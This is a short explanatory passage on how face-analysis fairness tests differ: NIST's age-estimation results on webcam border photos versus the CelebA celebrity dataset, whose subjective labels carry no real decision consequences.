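Webcam pictures of customers differ from professional photographs of celebrities, and this affects accuracy. In NIST's test, 22 of the 33 algorithms made larger average errors for people aged 18 to 24 on webcam pictures from border crossings than on standardised application photographs. Microsoft found that poor image quality caused some errors that had looked like unfairness, and acknowledged that dark or blurry pictures may be more common for some demographic groups. Testing on well-lit photographs of celebrities would not reveal such a difference between groups.

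NIST can compare an age estimate with a recorded age, while CelebA's "Young" label is only one company's judgement. A classifier that reproduces that judgement would not help a shop enforce an age limit.

Few real decisions depend on CelebA attributes such as blond hair or a pointy nose. In an age check, by contrast, one kind of error lets a child buy alcohol and the other makes an adult look for identification, and a shop can weigh these consequences when it chooses a threshold. Most CelebA targets have no comparable consequences, so researchers can't use the dataset to decide how many extra errors on one group are acceptable to prevent an error on another.
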